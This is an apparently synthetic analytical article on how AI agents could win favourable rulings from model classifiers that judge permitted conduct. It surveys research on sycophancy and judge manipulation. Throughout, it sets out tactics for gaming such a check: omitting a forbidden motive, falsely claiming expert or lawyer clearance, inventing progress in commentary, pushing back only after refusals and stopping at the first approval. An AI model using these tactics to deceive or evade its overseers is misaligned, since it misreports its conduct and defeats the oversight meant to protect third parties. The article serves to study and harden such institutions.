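# How AI agents can win favorable rulings from model classifiers by rephrasing and asking again

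## Language models that rule on what an agent may do

A model classifier is a language model that reads a description of some conduct and returns "permitted" or "forbidden". Its likely users include AI agents, which are programs that carry out general instructions from a person or firm over many steps with little supervision, in tasks such as buying goods, agreeing contracts and answering complaints. An agent repeatedly faces questions that its instructions do not settle, and it could submit them to a classifier before it acts. However, the agent, or whoever it works for, often benefits from a ruling of "permitted". The agent also writes the description that the classifier reads, and it can submit a new one if the first is refused.

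### Why a group needs one set of labels

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics at Johns Hopkins University, and the political scientist Barry Weingast introduced the idea of a classification institution, a body that publicly judges which conduct is permitted in a group and which its members may punish. A court can serve as one, as could the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), they borrowed the term from machine learning, where a classifier is a function that sorts data into fixed categories, as a spam filter sorts e-mail.

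Their model has two buyers who deal repeatedly with the same seller, who sometimes gets a chance to gain at a buyer's expense. Whether the buyer regards this as a breach of contract depends on her own standard, which nobody else can observe. She can punish the seller only by not buying for one period. One buyer's boycott costs the seller too little to deter him, so deterrence requires both buyers to boycott. Boycotts also cost the buyers, so neither will start one unless she expects the other to join. Because their standards are private, she cannot tell when the other will think a boycott is due.

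A public institution solves this problem by labeling each act "breach" or "not breach". Both buyers see the label and know that the other sees it, and the seller can predict what will bring a boycott. The institution doesn't need police, but its labels must match each buyer's own standard often enough to make the occasional costly boycott worthwhile for her.

Hadfield and Weingast use this set-up to derive a list of "legal attributes" that the institution must have. Its labels must be public, clear, consistent and stable, and apply to future conduct. They must also be general, so that people can predict the label for a new case. One recognised authority must settle doubtful cases. Its reasoning must be neutral and impersonal, so that the same facts give the same label whoever applies the rules. The process must be open to evidence and argument from the people with a stake in it. The list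 comes from reasoning about a small model, not from data, though much of it resembles what legal philosophers had already written about the rule of law.

Before joining a boycott, a buyer must be able to guess the label correctly and believe that the other buyer and the seller will make the same guess and expect her to make it. Doubt about any of these undermines the rest, so Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the system can tolerate much less noise than one person deciding alone could. A language model's label adds this kind of noise if it changes with the wording of the question or the number of times someone asks. Such a label also fails the test of impersonal reasoning, because a skilled writer and a clumsy one get different labels on the same facts.

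The group also has to agree on whose labels count. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) applied the model to language-model agents. They built a fruit-harvesting game in which institutions approve or disapprove of ways of harvesting, and the other players may or may not follow a given institution. Some agents had an added component for identifying which institution the group treated as authoritative. These agents identified it faster than agents without the component and were better at ignoring an institution that nobody followed.

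### Model Specification Institutions

By watching others, people learn much of what their group will punish. Agents are still poor at this, which is one reason to give them somewhere to ask what is allowed. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) placed a newcomer agent among agents that were debating exam questions under a hidden rule. The study used 48 arbitrary rules, such as writing "brimble" for "because". A newcomer that broke the rule got only "No response." from the others. Newcomers with only a memory of earlier debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even when a frontier model wrote their answers. Components designed to infer the rule helped, but agents with them also copied group habits that nobody enforced. Real norms are less strange, and many of them will have appeared in models' training data, so the result may overstate the problem.

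*NormGym* (2026) tests agents on practical tasks with norms they have to discover. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed the task in 95.7% of cases, but it both completed the task and followed the norm in 55.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did both in 44.0%.

Better instructions would close only part of the gap. An essay on AI and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University points out that no principal can foresee every situation its agent will meet, and that laws and norms have gaps too. Human communities fill those gaps by turning to a recognised authority when a case comes up. The essay proposes an equivalent for AI agents, the Model Specification Institution (MSI).

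In an MSI, citizen assemblies, expert panels or juries would write and maintain a document setting out the community's standards. AI developers would have no say in choosing their members. The institution would use this document to produce labelled examples and reward models (models that score behavior during training), so that developers could train agents on the standards. It would also provide or support an API that programs could query for judgments while an agent is working.

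The Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests two ways for the API to answer difficult questions. It could refer the question to a human jury immediately, or it could return a prediction of what such a jury would decide, with the predictions checked against real jury cases. The essay doesn't specify what kind of system would make the prediction. A language model is the obvious candidate, since the questions would arrive as text and in numbers that no jury could handle. An MSI built that way would send questions to a model classifier first.

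Rulings are vulnerable to rephrasing when they depend on reasons and circumstances, which the language model must judge. Some queries would not require such judgment. For example, the essay also describes a hypothetical state-run MSI that tells agents whether a valid court order exists, and a search of court records can answer that however the agent words the question.

Nobody appears to have built an MSI, and the essay describes only what one would or could do. In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) presented digital institutions for AI as a potential need. An article in the newsletter AI Frontiers, which draws on a workshop that Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety hosted in August 2026, describes proposals for agent IDs and registration, reports on how models behave after deployment, and limits on what agents can do in financial systems. The article also considers legal personhood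 for AI, but it does not propose a service that rules on conduct.

Private checks on agents already exist. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system for running agents in which the operator writes a file of ranked rules that cannot change while the agent runs. In its worked example, a user asks the agent to send an unreviewed report to an outside client, a legal requirement outranks the request, and the system returns "PROHIBITED". The system gets that verdict from a fixed ranking, whereas a model classifier would have to interpret a text. It also differs from a public ruling service because no community wrote the rules and no outsider uses the verdict to decide whom to punish. Most evidence on how a public service would hold up therefore has to come from language models that do similar jobs, such as screening requests or grading answers.

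### One query and its parts

The running example comes from the scenarios in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. A large retailer has an agent that chooses among perhaps thousands of suppliers, far more than a person could supervise, by price, quality and record of keeping contracts. The retailer belongs to a trade association with an MSI, and the association's rule forbids members' agents to give in to political pressure when they choose suppliers. A local elected official urges the retailer to stop buying from a supplier that opposed the official's re-election, and the agent plans to do so.

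The supplier has also delivered several recent orders late. Lateness would be a good reason to drop it, but the agent would have kept the supplier if the official hadn't sent the message. The essay presents the political message and the late deliveries in separate scenarios. Combining them lets the agent give a true and respectable reason for dropping the supplier when it is acting on a forbidden one.

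The querying party is whoever asks for the ruling and gains from approval, either the agent or the person it acts for, and here it is the agent. The text it submits is the description, which is distinct from the conduct described, and the classifier's answer to one query is the ruling. The essay writes a classification scheme as a function, C: S × A → {0, 1}, which takes the state of the world and an action and labels the action permissible or impermissible. A model classifier receives only a text about the state and the action. Since a language model can also answer the same text differently on different occasions, the querying party faces an approval rate, the probability p that one query about a given act returns "permitted". Even if the act is fixed, p can change with the description, which the querying party chooses.

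| Part of the query | In the example | What the querying party controls |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Dropping the supplier because the official asked | The act and the reason for it, which the classifier cannot observe |
| Description | "This supplier has delivered recent orders late. May we stop buying from it?" | Every word and every omission |
| Classifier | The model behind the association's API | Which classifier to ask, if there are several, but not how it works |
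| Ruling | "Permitted" or "forbidden" | How many rulings to collect, but not what any one of them will be |
| Third parties | Other members, suppliers and customers who might shun a retailer that bows to pressure | Which rulings they see, unless the institution publishes them all |

This puts the institution in a weaker position than in the original theory. Hadfield and Weingast assume that both buyers observe everything the seller does, so the only open question is how to label it. A classifier that rules before the act doesn't have these shared facts, only the account of the party that wants to go ahead. Nobody has asked the supplier, which could say that its late deliveries never troubled anyone until the official wrote.

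### Five routes to approval, and honest questions

The purchasing agent can try to get its "permitted" in five ways.

- It can describe the act favorably, for instance by reporting the late deliveries and omitting the official, which makes a selective description: true in every sentence, but without a fact that matters to the ruling.
- It can argue with a refusal in the same conversation without offering any new facts, which is pushback.
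- It can ask again, either by sending the identical query in the hope of a different ruling (resampling) or by sending the same facts in other words (rephrasing).
- It can revise, changing each new description in the light of earlier rulings, which is adaptive search.
- It can choose another classifier, the counterpart of what lawyers call forum shopping, where a party picks the court most likely to rule its way.

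An agent can combine these methods and may end up with one approval and many refusals. Selective reporting means showing others the approval and hiding the refusals that came before it. If the retailer shows the other members of its association only the "permitted" ruling, they have no reason to shun it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay distinguishes normative competence, the ability to anticipate and avoid punishment, from normative compliance, which is keeping to the community's labels even when a violation would probably go unpunished. It measures compliance by "sanction regret", roughly the number of punishable acts an agent commits beyond what the group's equilibrium allows, as counted by a fully informed observer. The approval lowers the purchasing agent's risk of punishment, so the agent looks more competent, but its sanction regret does not improve because the informed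 observer knows about the official.

Agents also have good reasons to ask again. The rule may be unclear about whether "political pressure" covers an official who passes on a safety warning about the supplier's goods. The classifier may have misread the description and mistaken the official for a customer. Or the agent may have accidentally left out something relevant. The open process that Hadfield and Weingast require has to allow for these cases, so an institution cannot simply refuse to hear a party a second time. In an honest request, the agent asks what the rule means or makes its description of the conduct more accurate, and an honest agent would send the request even if it expected the correction to count against it. Pushback and resampling do neither, and rewording until something passes may even make the description less accurate.

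The text of a single query often does not reveal which kind it is. A second retailer that really is dropping its supplier over late deliveries could send the sentences in the table word for word, and the classifier would have to treat both retailers alike. A log of past queries gives an institution more evidence, because it can identify linked queries, which are about the same act or from the same party. An approval after four linked refusals deserves closer scrutiny than a first answer does. An institution could also adopt finality, the rule that a ruling is binding and may be reopened only on stated grounds, such as a new fact or a demonstrable misreading.

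Linking queries by party requires knowing who is asking, and the means to do that are also missing. Registering and identifying autonomous agents is still a proposal in Hadfield's (2026) *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, which notes that the United States has no registration regime specific to AI.

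## Describing conduct in a favorable way

The purchasing agent can slant its first description in four ways. It can rephrase the facts, select among them, lie, or tell the story from its own side, emphasizing the retailer's troubles and motives and leaving out the supplier's.

| What the agent does | What it might write | What the text alone can show |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrases | "This supplier's recent orders came late. A local official whose re-election it opposed has also asked us to drop it. May we?" | Nothing wrong, since the facts are all there, with the respectable one first |
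| Selects | "This supplier has delivered recent orders late. May we stop buying from it?" | Nothing, since an honest retailer could send the same words |
| Tells its own side | "We have put up with one late order after another, and our stores depend on goodwill in the town. An official there, hurt by the supplier's campaign against re-election, has asked us to look elsewhere. Surely we may?" | That an interested party is speaking, but not what the supplier would reply |
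| Lies | "Nobody outside the company has asked us to drop this supplier." | Only a contradiction, either within the text or with a record that the classifier can look up |

Let F(d) be the set of facts that a careful reader could recover from a description d. Rephrasing d as d′ doesn't change that set, so F(d′) = F(d). Selection removes a relevant fact, which makes F(d′) a proper subset of F(d), and a lie adds something false. Telling one's own side can't be identified this way, because a partisan account can contain every fact and persuade only through order and emphasis, though most also omit something.

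Rephrasing can easily become selection. If the agent writes that the official "raised concerns about" the supplier, what looks like softer wording omits the official's request and the reason for it. Whether selection becomes lying depends partly on what information the classifier requires. If the agent must state whether anyone outside the company requested the change, it has to mention the official or write something that the official's message would later disprove.

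### The same facts in other words

If a classifier changes its ruling when the same facts are rephrased, at least one of the two rulings is wrong, because the rule gives the same facts the same label. Experiments can measure how often this happens. Lawyers have run some of the largest, because American judges have begun to ask chatbots what words mean.

In the best-known of these tests, the law professor Jonathan Choi put five legal questions to language models in 2,000 paraphrases each (*Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, 2025). *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that he found considerable sensitivity to wording across several models, training methods and ways of reading off the answer. Choi generated the paraphrases to test robustness, so an agent that searched for favorable wordings could presumably do better than the average paraphrase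 did.

Kieffaber and his co-authors, who make a commercial product called Arbitrus, replied to Choi in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead* (2025). They agree with Choi about language models and propose using Arbitrus instead. They use "classifier" to mean a type of AI other than a large language model, which is narrower than the usual sense. They gave Arbitrus what they call a "mini-Choi test" and report that it was perfectly consistent across all the wordings and invented no material. They also argue that consistency, so long as people can amend it, is the highest aim of any judge.

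These results come from people with a product to sell. *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) names Gandall as chief executive and McLaren as chief technology officer of Fortuna Arbitration, the company behind Arbitrus, and mentions a patent application. LawNext's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service Promising Reduced Costs* (2025) reported that the company would charge a tenth of what traditional arbitration costs. LawNext also cites an earlier test on 100 hypothetical scenarios, but that too came from the developers. An outside test would be stronger evidence than either. Consistency is also easy to achieve if nothing else counts, since a program that answers "forbidden" to everything is perfectly consistent.

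*Prompting from the bench* is independent of any vendor and covers many more cases. It is about "ordinary meaning", the way an ordinary speaker of English would understand a word in a law or contract. In one real dispute, the question was whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. The researchers took 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts and asked about each in nine forms, keeping the facts and the contract the same. Some forms swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", or reversed the order of two lettered options. Others asked whether the person was *not* covered, or whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the person was covered.

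Purushothama and colleagues put the questions to fourteen open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and OpenAI's GPT-4. They read each answer from the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its first word. Slight changes in the form of the question could lead to very different conclusions, and the researchers point out that a party with an interest in the outcome could exploit this. The models' answers also correlated at best moderately with those that 1,338 native English speakers in the United States gave to similar questions.

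The purchasing agent could not use all of this variation in answers. Several of the nine forms contain a negation, which language models are known to handle badly, so some of the variation comes from misreading, not from flattering words. And if the association's API always puts the same question after the description, the agent can't choose between "yes or no" and "no or yes". The models are also old. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes a project that put 100 historical questions of interpretation to the better-known ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in more than 800,000 queries. The researcher concluded that the answers were arbitrary and inconsistent over time. Inconsistency over time complicates any test of paraphrases, because a model that answers identical text differently on different days will appear sensitive to wording even when it isn't. A good test also repeats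 the original wording and subtracts the variation in those answers.

A fixed question also has a hidden drawback. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, James Padolsey, an engineer at the Collective Intelligence Project, reports the results of varying the part of the query that the operator writes. Models changed their classification of the same ambiguous item nearly every time he altered the template or the order of the categories, and some models did so every time. An institution that settles on one template stops its members from exploiting this, but a different template would have given some of them different rulings, and nobody would know which were right. Clear cases are less affected, but an agent has little reason to ask about them.

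Most of these experiments vary the wording mechanically, whereas a self-interested agent would frame its question on purpose. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of framing on model judges as largely underexplored.

### Leaving facts out

Language models readily select facts when they write on someone's behalf. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) asked two models, OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, to summarize 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal cases and half in private disputes. Each model summarized every decision four times: once with no role, once as a judge, and once as each side's lawyer, which in criminal cases meant the prosecutor and the defense attorney.

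As a first check, the researchers had a third model compare o1's summaries with neutral ones from a Swiss law blog and score them from 0 to 10 for bias, based on what they left out. Summaries written in the role of a judge scored about 6.5. Those written as a defense attorney scored 0.48 higher, as a plaintiff's attorney 0.50 higher, and as a respondent's attorney 0.57 higher, but those written as a prosecutor scored only 0.15 higher. Half a point is a small difference on this scale, and a score of 6.5 for the impartial role suggests that the scoring model gave high bias scores to every role. The difference was consistent, though, in that when o1 wrote three summaries for the same role and case, their scores did not differ significantly.

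In criminal cases, o1's summaries averaged 670 words when it wrote for the defense and 380 when it wrote as a judge. The defense summaries were more selective even though they were longer, so a reader could not have detected the selectivity from their length.

For the main analysis, two other models listed the facts in each decision and checked which ones each summary included. Summaries for attorneys covered the relevant facts more selectively than summaries for neutral roles. They favored content that helped the client, even when the prompt included instructions to be balanced. The inclusion of the court's legal reasoning varied less predictably, depending on the model and the case.

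Some of this slant comes from following instructions. The attorney prompt told the model to support a client, while the prosecutor prompt told it to consider evidence on both sides, as Swiss law requires of prosecutors. But Cho and colleagues expect that models will increasingly infer a user's role from context and slant their summaries without being told to. A purchasing agent would not have to infer much, since it already works for the retailer. It could leave the official out of its description without anyone having decided to deceive the association.

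The Swiss study examined the summaries but did not submit them to another model for a ruling, so it does not show how many rulings selection would change. In the supplier's case, however, the change does not depend on any weakness in the classifier. Suppose the agent asks whether a retailer may drop a supplier for late deliveries. The association's rule forbids only giving in to political pressure, so "permitted" is the right answer. If the agent then submits the full facts, including that the retailer would have kept the supplier if the official had not written, "forbidden" is the right answer. Both rulings are correct because they concern different acts. The retailer is at fault afterwards, when it uses the first ruling to justify the second act.

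So training a classifier to resist rewording does not protect it against an agent that leaves out facts. If a developer trained a classifier until no paraphrase changed its ruling, the agent would still get its approval by not mentioning the official. Arbitrus would have the same weakness even if it performed exactly as its makers say.

The classifier can also be at fault. If the agent writes only "May we stop buying from this supplier?", a classifier that returns "permitted" has ruled too early, because the rule depends on the reason and the agent has not given one. The classifier should request the reason, or at least include its assumption in the ruling, as in "permitted if the reason is late delivery". That ruling would not cover what the retailer is really doing, and the supplier could point this out to the other members.

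### The same quarrel from each side

Researchers can test whether a model sides with whoever is speaking by giving it both parties' accounts of the same quarrel. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) included such a test in ELEPHANT, a benchmark for "social sycophancy", which is a model's tendency to protect a user's self-image when criticism is due. The benchmark uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. According to Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, the test has 1,591 posts whose writers the forum cleared, each paired with a version that retells the quarrel from the other party's perspective. The model reads the two versions separately and must answer either that the writer is at fault or that they are not. Its score is the share of pairs in which it clears both sides.

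For *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran 1,000 pairs on each of four models, once through the API that programs use and three times through the public chat interface.

| Model | Both sides cleared, API | Both sides cleared, chat interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
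| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

A model that clears both sides has cleared the party that the forum blamed, so the percentages are lower bounds on how often that party wins when it tells the story itself. Through the API, that party wins at least one case in nine with Gemini 3 Flash and more than four in five with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These figures are averages over many quarrels, so the approval rate p for any particular act could be far higher or lower.

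Chance explains little of this. With the setting for random variation at zero, Gemini's and Claude's API rates barely changed (10% and 22%), and DeepSeek's rose to 88.9%. In the chat interface, all three runs agreed on 91.4% of the pairs. The gap between the API and chat columns matters more for an institution, because the same model can clear both sides about twice as often, or half as often, depending on how people reach it. Klem and Peters could not tell which feature of the products was responsible. An association would have to run this test on its own classifier, with its own instructions in place, because a result for the underlying model would be weak evidence of how the classifier behaves.

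The retelling changes several things at once. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that a mother left to get drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In her version, the mother asks about "a much-needed night with my coworkers", which omits the bar and adds a sympathetic motive. The model cleared both. Klem and Peters say that clearing two opponents requires inconsistent moral judgments. That is true if both versions include the same material facts. If the mother left out something that matters, clearing her may be the right answer to what she wrote, as with the late deliveries. The measure doesn't separate inconsistent judgments from reasonable answers to incomplete accounts. It also judges fault by the votes of one online community, which Klem and Peters acknowledge are not objective moral truth.

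They also measured how often a model accepts the writer's characterization of events instead of challenging it, using 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed. The rate ranged from 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 63% for Gemini 3 Flash through the API, and reached about 93% for ChatGPT-5.3 in the chat interface. These rates are less reliable than the results from the paired quarrels, which come directly from the model's own one-word verdicts. Here GPT-4o scored the responses, and on a sample where two human annotators agreed with each other, GPT-4o found acceptance in 52% of responses while the annotators found it in 30%.

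A classifier that an institution built itself would probably have the same tendency. Many researchers have blamed the tendency on preference training, the late stage in which a model learns from people's choices between answers. Yang and colleagues tested this on three small models whose developers had released every intermediate version. On the parts of ELEPHANT other than the paired quarrels, the models scored between 41% and 53% before they learned to follow instructions and between 74% and 84% directly after. Preference training then changed the scores by at most four points. If larger models behave the same way, skipping preference training would not produce an impartial classifier.

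Hearing the supplier as well would correct the worst distortions of a one-sided account, but presentation would still matter. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play the plaintiff, the defendant and the judge in Chinese civil cases and scored how well each judgment matched the real court's. The average over 30 cases was 5.47. It rose to 5.82 when the researchers strengthened the plaintiff's role and fell to 4.91 when they strengthened the defendant's. Changing only the order of the evidence, not its content, lowered it to 5.09. The scores measure the quality of the judgment, not who won, the sample is small, and the same model acted as judge and scorer.

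### False commentary on a fixed record

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) separates an agent's account from its conduct more cleanly than any of these studies. It tests models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a website, such as booking or shopping. Each judge receives a record of the agent's actions, screenshots of the pages, and the agent's running commentary on its reasoning. The researchers collected 800 recorded attempts at 659 tasks. They left the actions and screenshots unchanged, had a model rewrite the commentary, and compared the verdicts of nine judges before and after. They looked for false approvals, meaning failed attempts that the judge passed as successes.

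Rephrasing the commentary without adding claims raised the rate of false approvals by 5 to 10 percentage points. Adding false claims worked better. Inventing progress that the agent had not made raised the rate by 20 to 30 points for two of the judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, and doubled it in the worst case. Claude Sonnet 4 was harder to sway, but its rate still rose by 7.8 points, or by half, when the commentary blamed the website for difficulties that had never occurred.

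An earlier trial in *Gaming the Judge* used two live agents built on the same model. The researchers told one to report its problems plainly and the other to sound confident and downplay its problems. The agents succeeded about equally often over 50 tasks, but two judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points. Instructions about tone can also change what an agent does, so the main experiment kept the actions fixed.

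The judges could have caught the invented progress, because the screenshots they saw did not support it. In cases the researchers examined closely, judges accepted a claim in the commentary without checking it against the actions, even when the actions clearly contradicted it. Poor reading of images explains only part of this. When GPT-4o received written captions instead of screenshots, invented progress still raised its false approvals by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 points with screenshots.

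All nine judges date from 2024 and 2025, and the ones that read images best were the hardest to fool, so newer models may well do better at this task. But even a better model needs evidence to check a claim against. The official's message is in the retailer's own files, so if the purchasing agent writes that nobody outside the company asked for the change, the classifier has only that sentence to judge by.

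## Arguing with the classifier after a refusal

Suppose the purchasing agent reports everything, including the official's message, and the classifier returns "forbidden". If the API lets the conversation continue, the agent can dispute the ruling, which sometimes reverses it even if the agent offers no new facts.

### Why an objection can reopen a ruling

A language model bases each answer on its context, which is all the text it has received so far. After a refusal, the context contains the description, the ruling and the objection. The chat format marks the objection as coming from the user but doesn't determine how much weight the objection deserves.

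Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested how much weight four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, give a user's claim. They took exam questions that the models answered correctly and added a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models often switched when the claim came from the user, and far more often when it came from a seemingly credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool. When the researchers told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer, the user's false claim moved the answers by about as much as before, so trying to please the reader can't explain much of the effect. The researchers conclude that models treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight.

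An agent can exploit this by making its objection look better supported. Most of the models shifted toward a wrong answer nearly as much when the user merely said a lookup tool had returned it as when the tool returned it directly. The purchasing agent could likewise write that the association's lawyers had cleared the change.

Training may have added to the weight models give to objections. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier research that traced this tendency partly to human ratings of model answers, which rewarded agreement. The size of this effect is uncertain. Preference training had little effect in Yang and colleagues' small models, but that test involved no objections.

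### Easy to unsettle, hard to steer

The most direct evidence on reopened rulings comes from *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026). The researchers had two models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, judge which answer was better in each of 100 pairs of chatbot answers. After the first decision, they tried several follow-ups on the same pair: repeating the question, neutrally asking the model to reconsider, and making challenges that favored one of the two answers. Some challenges only expressed doubt, some said that outside experts disagreed, and some argued for the favored answer.

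Repeating the question changed 2 of 200 decisions, and the neutral request changed none. Challenges that opposed the first decision reversed 49% of them. The researchers then ran a counterbalanced test, choosing which answer the challenge would favor regardless of the judge's decision.

| Result | Challenge always opposes the first decision | Favored answer chosen independently |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reversed | 49% | 19.4% |
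| Reversed when the challenge cited experts | 74% | 31.7% |
| Agreement with human preferences, before and after citing experts | 67%, then 48% | 63.7%, then 60.5% |
| Net movement toward the favored answer | Same thing as reversal in this test | −0.018 |

In the first test, every reversal is also a move toward the answer the challenge favored, so the result can't show whether the judge followed the suggestion or merely abandoned its decision. In the counterbalanced test, about half the challenges supported the judge's original answer, which should give it less reason to reverse and so lower the average reversal rate.

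The last row measures steering, which is the probability that the judge ends on the favored answer after a challenge minus the probability that it does so after a neutral request. Since there are only two answers, every reversal is either to the favored answer or away from it. If we again assume that the neutral request changed nothing, the two figures imply that about 8.8% of decisions switched to the favored answer and 10.6% switched away from it, even though the challenge supported it.

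By the same arithmetic, challenges that opposed the first decision reversed it only about 18% of the time in the counterbalanced test, so supportive challenges cannot explain the whole drop from 49%. Dutta and Moharir do not explain the rest of the gap, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for another judge or another set of challenges.

The purchasing agent only needs to get the classifier to drop "forbidden", because the only other ruling is "permitted", which the agent never challenges. This takes less control than steering a judge, which requires a party to be able to get whichever answer it names. Let p be the approval rate before any argument and q the chance that a challenge reverses a ruling of either kind. If the agent had to challenge every ruling, its final approval rate would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. By challenging only refusals, it gets p + (1 − p)q. With p at 30% and q at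 19.4%, those rates are 38% and 44%.

Stopping at the right moment matters more when there are several rounds. Dutta and Moharir challenged the judges three times in a row on each of 59 decisions. After the expression of doubt, 10.2% of the decisions differed from the original. That share rose to 39.0% after the appeal to experts and fell to 18.6% after the argument, but 27 of the 59 (46%) had changed at some point. An agent that stopped at the first approval would keep approvals that later rounds would have reversed.

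The researchers also combine reversal and steering, weighted equally, into a robustness score with a maximum of 1. The judges score 0.903 on the counterbalanced test because they lose no points on steering. That score overstates their robustness for an institution whose members can stop asking once they get an approval.

In the first test, 64% of the reversals that the researchers could compare with human preferences moved away from those preferences. The judges reversed 54% of the decisions that people disagreed with and 45% of those that people agreed with, but they had started with many more of the second kind. Their stated confidence was at least 70 out of 100 in every case, so it gave no warning. Their new explanations shared little wording with the old ones, which suggests that the judges wrote new justifications instead of finding mistakes in the old ones.

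Choosing the better chatbot answer differs from ruling on conduct, and a model may be slower to move from "forbidden" to "permitted" than the reverse. But agents will argue mostly about unclear cases. In the first test, challenges reversed 75% of decisions where the two judges had initially disagreed, compared with 43% where they had agreed, though they had disagreed on only 17 pairs.

### The same argument in a fresh session

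A model's response to an objection also depends on how the objection is presented. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) collected multiple-choice questions on which one model's answer conflicted with another's, chosen so that the first model was correct on about half of them. In one condition, the first model received the second model's answer and full reasoning as a user's rebuttal. In the other, it saw both answers side by side in a single message and picked the more accurate one.

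Averaged over eight models, an answer won 56.1% of the time when the user presented it as a rebuttal and 43.6% of the time when the model compared the two answers side by side. Seven of the eight models followed this pattern. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, at 37.6% for the rebuttal and 46.1% for the comparison.

Tone had a larger effect than reasoning. Casually asserting the other answer without giving reasons succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 24.1% for an impersonal request to assess the same answer, also without reasons.

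Persuasion can be useful when the first answer is wrong, so Kim and Khashabi also calculated a "correction rate", the share of wrong answers that a model gave up minus the share of right ones. It was 24.6 points for the side-by-side comparison, 21.1 for the full rebuttal and 17.1 for the flat assertion. Instead of continuing the conversation, an association could therefore show the first ruling and the agent's objection together to a fresh session of the classifier. That should help somewhat, but models in the side-by-side comparison still abandoned about 31% of their right answers.

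### What a flip rate leaves out

Most research on pushback reports a flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes after a challenge. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, show that we can learn little from this rate alone. They asked eleven frontier models to label 240 short first-person accounts "wrong" or "acceptable", a task close to a model classifier's job. They replayed each conversation with and without a single line of objection and counted only the difference. On a separate arithmetic task, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer in up to 26% of cases without any objection.

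The models most swayed by an objection differed depending on its wording. A fairly confident statement of the opposite verdict moved GPT-5 mini by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild remark that its answer seemed wrong moved it by 4.7. Haiku 4.5 moved more after the mild remark (21.7 points) than after the confident statement (13.1). Across ten of the models, the rankings under stated opinions and under bare disputes were almost unrelated. An association that tested its classifier with one kind of objection would therefore learn little about how it responds to the other.

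Averages also understate the effect on close cases, which are the ones agents care about. The confident opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5's answers by 25.5 points overall, but by 91.7 points on the ten accounts where its repeated answers were most divided. Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable shift, and GPT-6 Astra changed 2 of 24,000 answers in the main test. Choosing the right model can therefore nearly eliminate this weakness, at least against one-line objections that contain no argument.

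A model with a low flip rate may be ignoring good objections as well as bad ones. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a test of models that read images, Gemini 3.8 Flash was the least likely to yield to a false claim and also the least likely to accept a correction. Grok 4.6 resisted false claims about as well but accepted corrections much more often. A high flip rate is also ambiguous. On Huang and Zhang's arithmetic task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated after an objection, and it gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones. Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work, and in response to the confident opinion it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

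Flip rates also don't measure concessions in tone. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes models that apologise and agree that the user has a point while keeping their answer. A classifier that returns only a label avoids this problem, but one that explains its refusals could give the agent a friendly sentence to quote to other members.

### Which arguments move models

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tested arguments without social pressure. They had models write short arguments for wrong answers to exam questions, then showed these to seven models that had answered correctly. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. Differences between the models receiving the arguments explained about 77% of the variation in these rates, and differences between the models writing them explained 12%. Longer arguments worked better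 on some models but not on others.

Models gave up 80.8% of their correct answers on moral disputes and 74.7% on professional law, but only 20.9% on elementary mathematics. Questions about whether an action is permitted resemble those in morals and law, where it is easier to write a plausible case for the other side.

Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the flip rate by an average of 7.1 points. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) also found that, in moral dilemmas with no agreed answer, models were more influenced by views presented as their own earlier judgments. An agent could therefore claim that the classifier had accepted its reasoning before. A classifier that can look up its past rulings could reject such a claim if it were false.

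Wang and Koch had models answer on a seven-point scale and then argued for a different position. Arguments for a position one or two steps away moved the models 30% to 50% of the way to it, and arguments for one at least four steps away moved them 7% to 24% of the way. So a narrow refusal is probably easier to overturn than a clear one, though a ruling of "permitted" or "forbidden" doesn't show how close the case was.

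Agents could also choose among arguments. For each question, Nikeghbal and colleagues picked the argument that had changed the answers of the most models. The average flip rate rose from 50.2% to 61.5%, though GPT-5.1's rise was within the margin of error. They measured the gain on the same models they had used to pick the arguments, so it would probably be smaller on a new model.

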